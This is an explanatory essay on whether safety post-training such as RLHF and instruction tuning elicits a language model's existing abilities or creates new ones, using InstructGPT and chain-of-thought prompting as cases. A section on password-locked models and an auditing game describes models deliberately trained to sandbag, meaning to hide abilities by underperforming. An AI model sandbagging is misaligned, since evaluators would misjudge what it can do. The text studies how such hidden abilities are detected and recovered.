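# Eliciting latent capabilities versus creating new ones in judging safety research

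## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Some of this research has also made language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, far more useful, and researchers disagree about how to judge that. A method that gets a model to follow instructions may look like an advance in AI capabilities, which would add to the danger that safety research exists to reduce, or like a better way of using abilities the model already had.

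The standard case is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made by further training GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, on human demonstrations and on human rankings of its outputs. GPT-3 could perform many language tasks, but customers had to coax it with carefully written text. In January 2022, OpenAI replaced GPT-3 with InstructGPT as the default for customers of its programming interface. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. (Alignment research is the branch of safety research that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend.) Fortune (2022) reported that the interface was then OpenAI's only commercial product. ChatGPT followed later in 2022, and Lambert's textbook on these training methods, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), credits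 the technique in its title with making that release such a success.

Did OpenAI's alignment team advance AI capabilities by training GPT-3 to follow instructions? OpenAI's own interpretation was that the training, which produced InstructGPT, "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out with prompts. It argued that the extra training used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training, which left little room to teach the model anything new. OpenAI also conceded that a model that follows instructions may be easier to misuse, since some instructions are harmful. Alignment researchers disagreed about whether InstructGPT was more aligned than GPT-3. Some held that it was only more capable at many tasks. Others replied that on many inputs InstructGPT is trying to do what the user wants and GPT-3 is not. They used "aligned" to describe what a model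 is trying to do, whether or not it succeeds.

### What pretraining produces

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible next token is. To generate a passage, software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. In the course slides *Lecture 1*, Lambert puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, from the web, books, code and other documents. Predicting that much text well requires more than grammar, and a model gets its fluency, its knowledge of the world and most of its broad abilities from pretraining.

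Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Its training did not favour answering a question over any other plausible continuation, and on the web a question may be followed by an answer, a second question or a list of links. Lambert gives an example with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong base model from Meta. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law, John McCain and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Given the same words, Tülu 3 405B, a model that has had further training, produced two sentences saying that Bush was president and that he served from January 2001 to January 2009. Both outputs contain the right name, but a user would notice that only Tülu 3 405B stopped once it had answered the question.

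The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, starts from the observation that making language models bigger does not inherently make them better at following a user's intent.

### Prompting, instruction tuning, reward models and RLHF

Prompting changes only the model's input text, not its parameters. With a base model, the user writes an opening whose natural continuation is the desired output. To get a sum from GPT-3, for instance, a user could write two or three sums with their answers and then the new sum without one. Researchers call this few-shot prompting. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) argues that in many cases the examples help the model locate a task it has already learned, rather than teach it the task. The evidence is that GPT-3 could do significantly better on prompts with no examples than on prompts with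 them, when removing the examples should have hurt performance if they had been teaching the task.

Post-training covers all training after pretraining, and it changes the model's parameters. It usually begins with instruction tuning, in which developers collect instructions with good responses and train the model to predict those responses token by token. This is the same procedure as in pretraining, applied to different text. After enough of this training, the model is likely to continue an instruction with a response to it. Instruction tuning can use much less data than pretraining. By Lambert's count, InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples at this stage, though Tülu 3 used about a million two years later.

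Base GPT-3 could already follow instructions to some extent. In *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model*, rpglover64 (2023) asked what the extra training had changed. A respondent, Jozdien, showed the base model following instructions from a very simple prompt, and described the ability as veiled behind a more general interface. Jozdien also pointed out that after a few lines the output began to repeat itself and add new questions. The ability could not have been sold as a product in that state.

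A reward model deals with a different difficulty. People can often tell which of two answers is more helpful, yet nobody can write "helpful" down as a formula. So developers show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train a second model to predict the choices. For a prompt x and a response y, this reward model gives a score r(x, y). The training assumes that a person will prefer response y₁ to response y₂ with probability

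σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an option that leads by two points is preferred about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. One benefit is lower cost. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model can then stand in for the human judges, so developers need their direct input much less often.

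Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error towards a higher reward. The language model generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left to itself this process can go wrong, because the reward model only approximates what people want and the language model may drift towards odd outputs that happen to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They look for the model π with the highest average value of

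r(x, y) − β · [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the new model gives to response y, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

This penalty is about 2.3β for raising a response from one chance in ten to near certainty, and about 13.8β for raising it from one in a million. Standard RLHF thus favours responses that the starting model was already fairly likely to give, which fits the idea that it brings out existing abilities rather than adding new ones. But the penalty grows only logarithmically as the starting probability falls, so it discourages new behaviour without ruling it out.

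Lambert calls the general idea the elicitation interpretation of post-training, meaning that the base model holds a great deal of potential and post-training extracts it. He compares a base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car, which a team keeps all season while it makes the car faster by improving other parts. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers raised its average on popular benchmarks from 35 to 48 by improving the post-training while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged. Lambert expects the interpretation to hold for light post-training but to fit the most heavily trained models less and less as reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the compute. Much of that newer training rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, rather than answers that people prefer. The growth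 of reinforcement learning also weakens OpenAI's argument from the 2% figure, which depended on post-training staying small.

### Why a side effect on capabilities would matter

A capabilities externality is an advance in general AI capabilities that arises as a side effect of safety research. The word "externality" comes from economics, where it means an effect of an activity on people who had no part in it, such as smoke from a factory.

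The worry is that safety work may also bring powerful AI systems closer. Suppose that a method for controlling very powerful systems needs eight more years of work, and that systems powerful enough to need it are ten years away. That leaves two years to spare. Now suppose that a safety project brings the method forward by three years, but also makes AI so much more useful that the powerful systems arrive three years earlier. The method will be ready in five years and the systems in seven, so the margin is still two years. The project may have done nothing to reduce the danger that motivated it, though it may have done good in other ways, such as giving today's users a less toxic product. If it had brought the systems forward by five years, there would have been no margin left.

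*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide for researchers concerned with existential risk, warns that naive attempts to advance safety can backfire in this way, and it asks researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. This request applies the principle of differential progress, also called differential technological development, which holds that people should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. By that standard, an absolute gain in safety is not enough, and a safety project earns credit only if it improves safety relative to general capabilities.

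The standard is hard to apply because the same change in a model can affect both its safety and its general capabilities. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a section of a textbook on AI safety, notes that more capable language models are better at avoiding harmful or unhelpful answers, but that the same growth in reasoning may make them better at deceiving people. Some definitions of alignment include this overlap. Lecture slides from Princeton University cite an informal definition by the AI researcher Sam Bowman, in which the problem is getting systems to reliably use the skills they have for things we want. Progress on alignment in that sense also makes the system more useful.

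OpenAI found that its training made the model worse at some academic language tasks, a loss it called an "alignment tax". It worked to reduce this loss because developers are less likely to adopt a safety method that harms performance. They should readily adopt a method that improves performance, but such a method is also the easiest to criticize for advancing capabilities.

### The 2020 argument about GPT-3

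The alignment researcher John Wentworth drew this distinction in a 2020 post about GPT-3, using addition as his example. GPT-3 could add, but asking for a sum directly was a poor way to get the answer, and putting a few worked sums before the question helped. Wentworth saw this as the typical alignment problem, because specifying the task so that the system does it was harder than building a system that can do it.

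He therefore treated alignment as mainly about the prompt and capability as mainly about the model. A prompt passed the alignment test if human writing that began with it would be likely to contain what the user wanted. The test of capability was how closely the model's text matched realistic human writing. Long addition was a capability problem because no prompt would get GPT-3 to do it.

Wentworth then asked whether capability or alignment limited the usefulness of such models. He thought the limit was clearly capability in the short term, but expected it to become alignment over a longer period, because developers had a clear path to more capable models and no comparable path to getting those models to do what people want. His example of the later stage was a request for the design of a cheap fusion generator. Cranks wrote most of the existing texts that claim to contain one, so a model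 that imitates human writing would tend to produce more crank writing, even if it could work out a real design. He also predicted that companies would soon make money from better alignment tricks, but doubted that the market would demand general or robust ones.

One commenter, discussing the division between prompt and model, objected that "alignment" might become a name for any gap between a current system and an ideal one. For example, if a program was bad at sorting words by whether people like the things they refer to, someone could call this an alignment failure even though the cause was poor numerical representations of the words. Wentworth answered that a failure is not an alignment failure if a system with better general predictive power would fix it. The commenter also thought that text completion was just a detail of GPT-3's interface, which OpenAI could engineer away. Another commenter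 guessed that the company would find a much better interface within a year. OpenAI had an early version of InstructGPT running by January 2021.

Wentworth's division is hard to use now because of that better interface. It is clear enough when the model stays fixed and only the prompt varies. But instruction tuning and RLHF do the job of a good prompt by changing the model, so they count as alignment if judged by their purpose and as capability if judged by what they change. The division also leaves open whether a gain in usefulness adds to the danger, and there are two main views on this. On the raw-competence view, risk depends on the most a model could do if someone brought out all its latent abilities, so a method that only makes existing abilities easier to use adds little or no risk. On the usability view, it also matters how reliably and cheaply people can put a model to work, because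 useful models attract deployment, investment and competitors, which bring more powerful models sooner.

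## When a model has an ability it does not use

Both the raw-competence view and the usability view assume that a language model can have abilities its users do not see. A latent ability is something a model does not do in ordinary use but can do under some feasible prompt, light training or sampling budget (the number of answers someone is prepared to generate). The clarity of this definition depends on how precisely "can", "feasible" and "light" are defined.

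### What "can" means for a model

A sleeping pianist can play the piano, although she is not playing it. One long-standing explanation in philosophy is that a person who would succeed at something if she tried is able to do it. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this conditional analysis to machine learning. On their account, a model that would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried" has that capability. They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that models have intentions.

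A simpler account that left out trying would count some coincidental successes as abilities. On that account, a model can do a task if it reliably gets the task right under some set of conditions, such as a particular prompt. This covers a model that fails with one prompt and succeeds with another. But suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model would reliably give the correct answer without adding the numbers.

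Harding and Sharadin count a model as "trying" to add when adding explains its output better than any alternative, such as repeating a number from the prompt or picking one at random. An evaluator can check this by changing the input in two ways. Replacing 23 with 24 in "What is 23 + 34?" changes the sum, so the output should change. Rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" keeps the sum the same, so the output should stay the same. The model instructed to output 57 fails the check because it gives that number whatever the question is. A model that adds carelessly can pass the check even when its answers are wrong, because it is still trying to add.

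The evaluator repeats the check over many questions and several sets of conditions, throws out the answers that were not attempts, and counts how many of the rest are right. If the model's attempts reliably succeed under at least one set of conditions, the model has the ability.

On this account, a method can improve results in two ways. It can get the model to attempt the intended task instead of a different one, which worked examples in a prompt help to do, or it can make an attempt more likely to succeed, as prompting the model to write out its reasoning does. Harding and Sharadin think RLHF mostly affects whether a model tries. After RLHF, a model produces hate speech in far fewer situations, but for most purposes it is just as likely to succeed when it does try.

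This account of ability has a problem that philosophers first raised about people. If RLHF worked so well that no prompt could ever get the model to produce hate speech, most of us would say that the model had lost the ability. Yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that the action be practically available to the model, which they would measure by the probability that the model assigns to outputs that carry out the action. Ability then becomes a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how much probability is enough.

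### Why bare possibility is too weak

A model should not count as having an ability just because its chance of showing it is above zero. A language model uses a function called softmax to turn its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities, which are all above zero. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is above zero too. (Some software discards the least likely tokens before choosing, which rules out some passages.) If any chance above zero were enough, almost every model could already write almost any text, including any correct proof short enough for it to write down, and training could never create an ability.

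A model does not have an ability just because it could produce the right answer. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM could give any answer a real model gives, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular 20-token sentence is about 1 in 10⁹⁴.

### Accessible support and its four regimes

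In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) draw the distinction by what a model can produce in practice rather than by what is merely possible. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with finite amounts of sampling, search and training. Post-training counts as elicitation if it makes behaviours inside this set more likely, and as capability creation if it brings new behaviours into the set.

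Li and Liu then distinguish four regimes, according to how hard the desired behaviour is to reach from the base model.

In *demonstration-covered elicitation*, the base model already produces the behaviour often and the training examples cover it well, so training only makes it more dependable. Li and Liu put many cases of instruction following, formatting and style in this category. GPT-3 before its extra training is a plausible example, since it could follow a simple instruction for a few lines before its output strayed from it.

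In *tail reweighting*, the base model rarely produces the behaviour, but complete examples turn up in enough samples. Training that selects these rare successes can make them common. Benchmark scores may then jump, which Li and Liu warn is easily mistaken for a new capability.

*Barrier-crossing discovery* concerns behaviours that require a long run of unlikely steps. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. A complete attempt then succeeds about once in a million. If a program checks each step and has the model try again after a mistake, the model needs two tries per step on average, or about 40 in all. The model is no better at any single step, but this search lets it complete the whole task. According to Li and Liu, step-by-step rewards, tools and interaction with an environment can also cross a barrier.

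In the *unsupported* regime, the base model never produces the behaviour and the training data does not contain it. The developer therefore has no examples to use for instruction tuning and no successes to reward with reinforcement learning, and must add new information, for example through more pretraining. Li and Liu define this regime as one where the behaviour has a probability of exactly zero. Since they also say that a language model assigns zero probability to almost nothing, it makes more sense to read the definition as a probability too small for the behaviour to appear in any realistic number of samples.

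The name of a training method does not determine whether it elicits an existing capability or creates a new one. Instruction tuning can create a capability if the demonstrations come from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning may only amplify existing capabilities if a strong penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Li and Liu offer accessible support as a diagnostic idea and do not give a single way to measure it. They say that its boundaries depend on the base model, the decoding method, the success criterion and the amount of compute.

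### How far training can raise a rare answer

The difference between a rare answer and an unreachable one can be put in numbers. The RLHF objective, average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, has an exact solution:

q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β).

As before, x is the prompt, y is a possible response and β is the weight of the penalty. The starting model gives y probability p₀(y|x), the ideal trained model gives it probability q(y|x), and R(x, y) is the reward for y. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get q, we multiply each p₀ by its exponential factor, then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

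At the best q, the quantity R(x, y) − β · log[q(y|x)/p₀(y|x)] must be the same for every response, because if it were higher for one response than for another, shifting a little probability towards the first would improve the total. Setting the quantity equal to a constant and solving for q gives the formula.

Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer gets 0, and β is 0.2. Each right answer then has a factor of exp(1/0.2) = exp(5), which is about 148, and each wrong answer has a factor of 1. If the starting model is right 1% of the time, the right answers have a weight of 0.01 × 148 = 1.48 and the wrong ones a weight of 0.99. The trained model is therefore right with probability 1.48/(1.48 + 0.99), or about 60%.

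If the starting model is right once in a million times, the same training still multiplies its odds by 148, but the model is then right only about 0.015% of the time. A user would notice the large change in the 1% case but would not notice this one.

A smaller penalty allows larger changes. With β at about 0.07, the formula would raise the probability of the one-in-a-million answer to 50%. A developer could also get it past 50% by keeping β at 0.2 and repeating the training, using each trained model as the next starting point. The probability would reach about 2% after the second round and 77% after the third.

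But the formula describes an ideal result, in which training has taken account of the reward for every possible response. Real training can reward only the responses the model generates. If a run generated 100,000 answers to this question, there would be less than a 10% chance that any of them was right, and without a right answer the run would have nothing to reinforce. For very rare answers, the number of samples can matter more than the size of the penalty.

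### How many samples it takes to find one

Researchers measure what repeated sampling can reach with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, then all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p at 1% and 100 samples, the chance of getting the answer at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An answer that a user would rarely see in ordinary use will therefore probably turn up in that many samples. The table applies both formulas to four starting points.

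| Right before training | Right after training (β = 0.2) | pass@100 before training | Samples for a 95% chance of one right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 60% | 63% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 13% | 9.5% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.015% | 0.01% | about 3 million |

Pass@k gives credit if any of k sampled answers is right, so a high score is useful in practice only to someone who can recognise the right answer. A programmer with good tests can run 100 candidate programs and keep one that passes, but a patient given 100 different diagnoses has no similar way to pick the right one. Researchers also use pass@k to compare reasoning models with their base models, to see whether reinforcement learning has added any new abilities.

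### Password-locked models

Researchers can't be sure that an ordinary model has a latent ability until they bring it out, and the training they use to do so may have created it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by using models in which they had hidden abilities. They wanted to know how far developers can trust fine-tuning to uncover abilities when testing models for dangerous ones.

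Their definitions are close to the ones above. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply the capability. If the capability is translating French words, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not.

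The researchers locked a model by training it to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers when the password was missing or wrong. The password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the question. In the programming task, for instance, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote code like a model with 1 billion unless the password was there. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. They knew how much there was to recover because they could measure the model's performance with the password.

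On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Fine-tuning on one subject often recovered performance in others too, even when each subject had its own password.

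Recovery was worse when the demonstrations were poor. When they came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, performance often stayed far below the level reached with the password, no matter how many examples the researchers used.

They also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations. One version generated 640 answers per round, trained the model on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors in code. It did worse on mathematics. The model had the mathematical ability, but this method could not elicit it because the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so produced hardly any correct solutions to reward.

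These results may make elicitation look easier than it usually is. The researchers had trained the strong behaviour into the models for the same tasks they tested, so it may have been easier to elicit than a naturally latent ability. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

Later work has confirmed the main finding and complicated it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models, some of which secretly sandbagged, meaning they deliberately performed below their ability, and a second team tried to identify those models. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in both of the sandbagging models in the main game. But on a set of computer-security exercises, it raised one model's accuracy by about 35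 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13, so the training had done more than remove the password lock. Models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved too, one of them by 10 points on difficult science questions. A gain after light training therefore does not show that anyone had hidden the ability, or that the model fully had it before the training.

Sometimes no training is needed. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which still uses password-locked models as a test case, notes that writing the start of the model's response for it partly recovers the hidden ability.

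### How much training counts as light

Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a different model from the original. But they accept that success after very little fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. They also suggest that the compute required could measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

Researchers can also count how many parameters must change to bring out an ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports experiments that trained only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold no more than 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text. That is very little room to store a new skill, so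 most of what training brought out must already have been in the other parameters.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the information directly. Before the model trains on each example, they record how badly it predicts the right answer, expressed in bits. From this they subtract the finished model's average on new examples of the same kind, and they add up the differences:

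excess description length = Σᵢ (loss on example i before training on it − average loss of the finished model on new examples).

The total is an estimate of how much information useful for new cases the model has absorbed from the training data. Their theory associates elicitation with a total that is small relative to the improvement, and teaching with one that is large. *Bits That Count* reports experiments with the same measure, in which a few bits from a single example were often enough to elicit a large part of a model's maximum performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more bits.

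A little information can have a large effect because an example can pick out a task without teaching it, as few-shot prompts seem to do. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" has several defensible responses, including "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem", and one example shows which kind the user wants.

The researchers also tested this interpretation directly by first teaching a model a related skill, such as multiplication. A task that had looked like teaching then began to look like elicitation, and the information it needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. An ability created in one round of training can therefore be latent when the next begins.

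However, the measure can give different totals for the same ability under different training procedures, even with the same data and starting model. Anyone who claims that the training was light therefore has to specify the procedure.

### Hard cases

A model that knows nothing about a subject will get a quarter of four-option questions right by chance. Its pass@10 is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, so it appears able to answer nearly every question. The reweighting formula has the same problem. Training that rewards the right option on one question can raise that option's probability from 25% to 98%, but the model will still be guessing on the next question. Harding and Sharadin's test rules out guessing because a guesser's answers do not change appropriately when the question changes in relevant ways. Pass@k is little evidence of ability unless k is small compared with the number of plausible guesses,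 or a checker looks at the working as well as the final answer.

*Training on the answers.* If developers fine-tune a model on the answers to a test, it may score perfectly but have learned only those answers, which testing it on new questions would reveal. Excess description length handles the extreme case correctly. If the training labels are random, the model can memorise all of them, but its predictions on new examples do not improve and the excess description length stays near zero.

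The experiments of Taylor and colleagues include a less obvious case. After fine-tuning on one winning game of tic-tac-toe, most of the models they tested won nearly every time. The opponent always made the same replies, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. Like the dictionary in the translation prompt, the demonstration supplied a way to pass the test, so the result is weak evidence of whether the models could play tic-tac-toe before the fine-tuning.

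Suppose a model can multiply two ten-digit numbers only with a calculator. Harding and Sharadin define the model as its parameters and architecture, and treat most of the surrounding software as conditions of the test. But when the software is complex enough, they say, it makes sense to count the combination as a new model. Greenblatt and colleagues leave gains from tools out of their study because tools can expand what a model can do. It seems most natural to say that the model alone has a latent ability to use a calculator, and that the model and calculator together can multiply. For someone worried about misuse, though, the combination may be what matters, since calculators and search engines are easy to get.

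Someone using a chatbot has almost no chance of seeing an answer that appears once in a million attempts. But if each answer costs a tenth of a cent, a million cost $1,000, which a company might pay for a valuable design or a working piece of code. The company would also need a way to find the right answer. A program might check a million answers overnight, but a person reading one a minute, day and night, would need almost two years. The model has the same ability either way, but the company can use it only with an automatic checker.

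An ability is latent only relative to a budget, so a claim about latent ability is incomplete unless it states the budget. The budget must cover the allowed prompts, the number of samples and the means of checking them, the amount and kind of training, and any tools. Suppose a new technique raises the chance of a right answer from one in a million to one in a hundred. The technique has created an ability for someone limited to a few hundred samples, but for someone who could already draw and check three million, it has elicited an existing ability and reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10,000.

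## What prompting, instruction tuning and reward models changed

Prompting gives the clearest cases of elicitation. If a new prompt turns wrong answers into right ones, the model already had whatever those answers required, unless the prompt supplied it. Instruction tuning and training with reward models are harder to classify because they change the model's parameters, so they could teach capabilities as well as elicit them.

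### Asking for the steps

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a few sentences of working, called a chain of thought, before the answer in each example of a few-shot prompt. In one example, a man has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The answer explains that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, whereas an ordinary prompt would give only the 11. A large model that reads such examples tends to write out working for the new question too. Asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 and bought 6 more, the model answered 27 after the ordinary prompt and 9, correctly, after the chain-of-thought prompt.

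The team wrote eight examples of this kind and used them on four of its five arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that take several steps. On GSM8K, the examples raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%, and that of a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 from 15.6% to 46.9%. The previous best score, 55%, came from a GPT-3 model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task and combined with a second model that checked its answers.

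The gain from a chain of thought depended on the content of the steps and on their coming before the answer. Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra computation from writing more tokens could explain the gain by having LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, write a row of dots before its answer. LaMDA scored 6.4% with the dots, 6.5% with the ordinary prompt and 14.3% with a chain of thought. When the working came after the answer, it scored 6.1%. A model that has written down an intermediate result can use it in the next step.

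Chain-of-thought prompting did not help small models. It lowered the GSM8K accuracy of a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters from 4.0% to 2.4%, and the small models' chains of thought were often fluent but illogical. One would expect this if the prompt brings out an ability that only the larger models have.

The eight examples might still have taught the method. In one test they did: the prompt showed how to join the last letters of the words in a two-word name, and the model only had to repeat the procedure on new names. PaLM still got 63% of four-word names right, though these were longer than any in the prompt, and it got none right with the ordinary prompt. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed this doubt in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* by giving the model no examples. They wrote "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model continue, then fed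 the whole text back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get a final answer.

The added sentence raised GPT-3's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. A prompt with eight examples that showed no working reached only 33.8% on MultiArith. The added sentence contains no arithmetic, so it meets Greenblatt and colleagues' standard that a reasonable prompt must not supply the capability. This version of GPT-3 had been instruction-tuned, which may have made it more responsive to such a request. But PaLM, which had not been instruction-tuned, also improved, from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. The sentence did not help on two sets of simpler arithmetic problems or on everyday common-sense questions.

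Wei and colleagues concluded that ordinary prompting gives only a "lower bound" on what a model can do. Two of the researchers tried hard to write a chain-of-thought prompt that would get a model to reverse a list of five items, and failed. A third then wrote one that worked perfectly. If the third had not tried, the team might have wrongly reported that the model lacked the ability.

### From a prompt to a training target

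A prompting trick helps only people who know it, so developers soon began to train models to write out their reasoning without being asked. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method from 2022 in which the model supplies its own training data. The model answers each question several times with written reasoning. The developer treats agreement among the final answers as a sign that they are right, uses it to select the better chains of thought, and fine-tunes the model on them. This raised scores on several mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, and it still helped when the researchers also used chain-of-thought prompting.

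Reinforcement learning on checkable answers later replaced prompting as the main way to get models to reason step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, developers have sold reasoning models that write long chains of thought by default. The prompt sentence that more than quadrupled a score in 2022 should do little for a model that already reasons this way.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) suggests that post-training improves how a model supplies context for its own later computation, and that it does so by drawing on capabilities the model already had after instruction tuning. Because a written step can preserve a mistake as easily as a correct result, the paper also raises the possibility that training changes when a model relies on, checks or revises what it has written. A prompt that asks for steps would not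 obviously bring out that habit, so training a model to reason may do more than make the effect of such a prompt permanent.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

InstructGPT has the same architecture and number of parameters as GPT-3 and differs only in the values of those parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes three stages of training.

1. *Demonstrations.* A team of about 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some of their own. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these, going through the set 16 times.
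2. *Comparisons.* For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of four gives 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the pairs. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the model it scored had 175 billion, because training a larger one could be unstable.
3. *Reinforcement learning.* OpenAI then applied RLHF to the model from the first stage, using the reward model and about 31,000 further prompts.

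Training the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the first stage and 60 for the reinforcement learning, or about 0.1% and 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.)

OpenAI then had contractors compare outputs on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Part of that gap came from poor prompting. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for a prefix for the customer's prompt that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with the better prefix 71% of the time.

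In the best-known result, the contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the prefix. A model less than a hundredth of the size is unlikely to have surpassed GPT-3 in knowledge or reasoning. The contractors were judging whether a response did what the prompt asked, and GPT-3 often did something else. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories. The largest InstructGPT wrote the story, although more than 96% of its further training data was in English. According to the paper, GPT-3 could also do such tasks with more careful prompting, and this is what OpenAI meant by "unlocking" abilities.

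Some of the gains are harder to explain by GPT-3 attempting the wrong task. On tasks such as summarising, where the output should only contain information from the input, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was also better at following harmful instructions, and was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic.

The reward model added to what the demonstrations achieved, and contractors preferred the model trained in all three stages to the one trained only to imitate demonstrations. The reward model helped even though its predictions were imprecise. For contractors whose rankings it had not seen, it predicted the preferred response 69.6% of the time, though the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

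The content of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) notes that FLAN, an early instruction-tuned model with 137 billion parameters, beat the larger GPT-3 in over 80% of evaluations when neither had examples in its prompt. But when OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN's training set, contractors still preferred InstructGPT's outputs to that model's 78% of the time. FLAN's data came from standard language benchmarks, which contain many classification and question-answering tasks. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, and most of the rest was open-ended writing and brainstorming.

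The training brought much smaller gains on standard benchmarks. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers more often than GPT-3, but it paid an alignment tax, scoring worse on reading comprehension, choosing sensible endings for passages and translating French into English. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some ordinary pretraining into the third stage. The final model beat GPT-3 at choosing endings but still trailed it at translation and on two reading tests. A general increase in ability should have raised these scores. They mostly did not rise, which is good evidence that the training changed which tasks the model attempted, and how it attempted them, more than what it could do.

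### How much a model learns from alignment training

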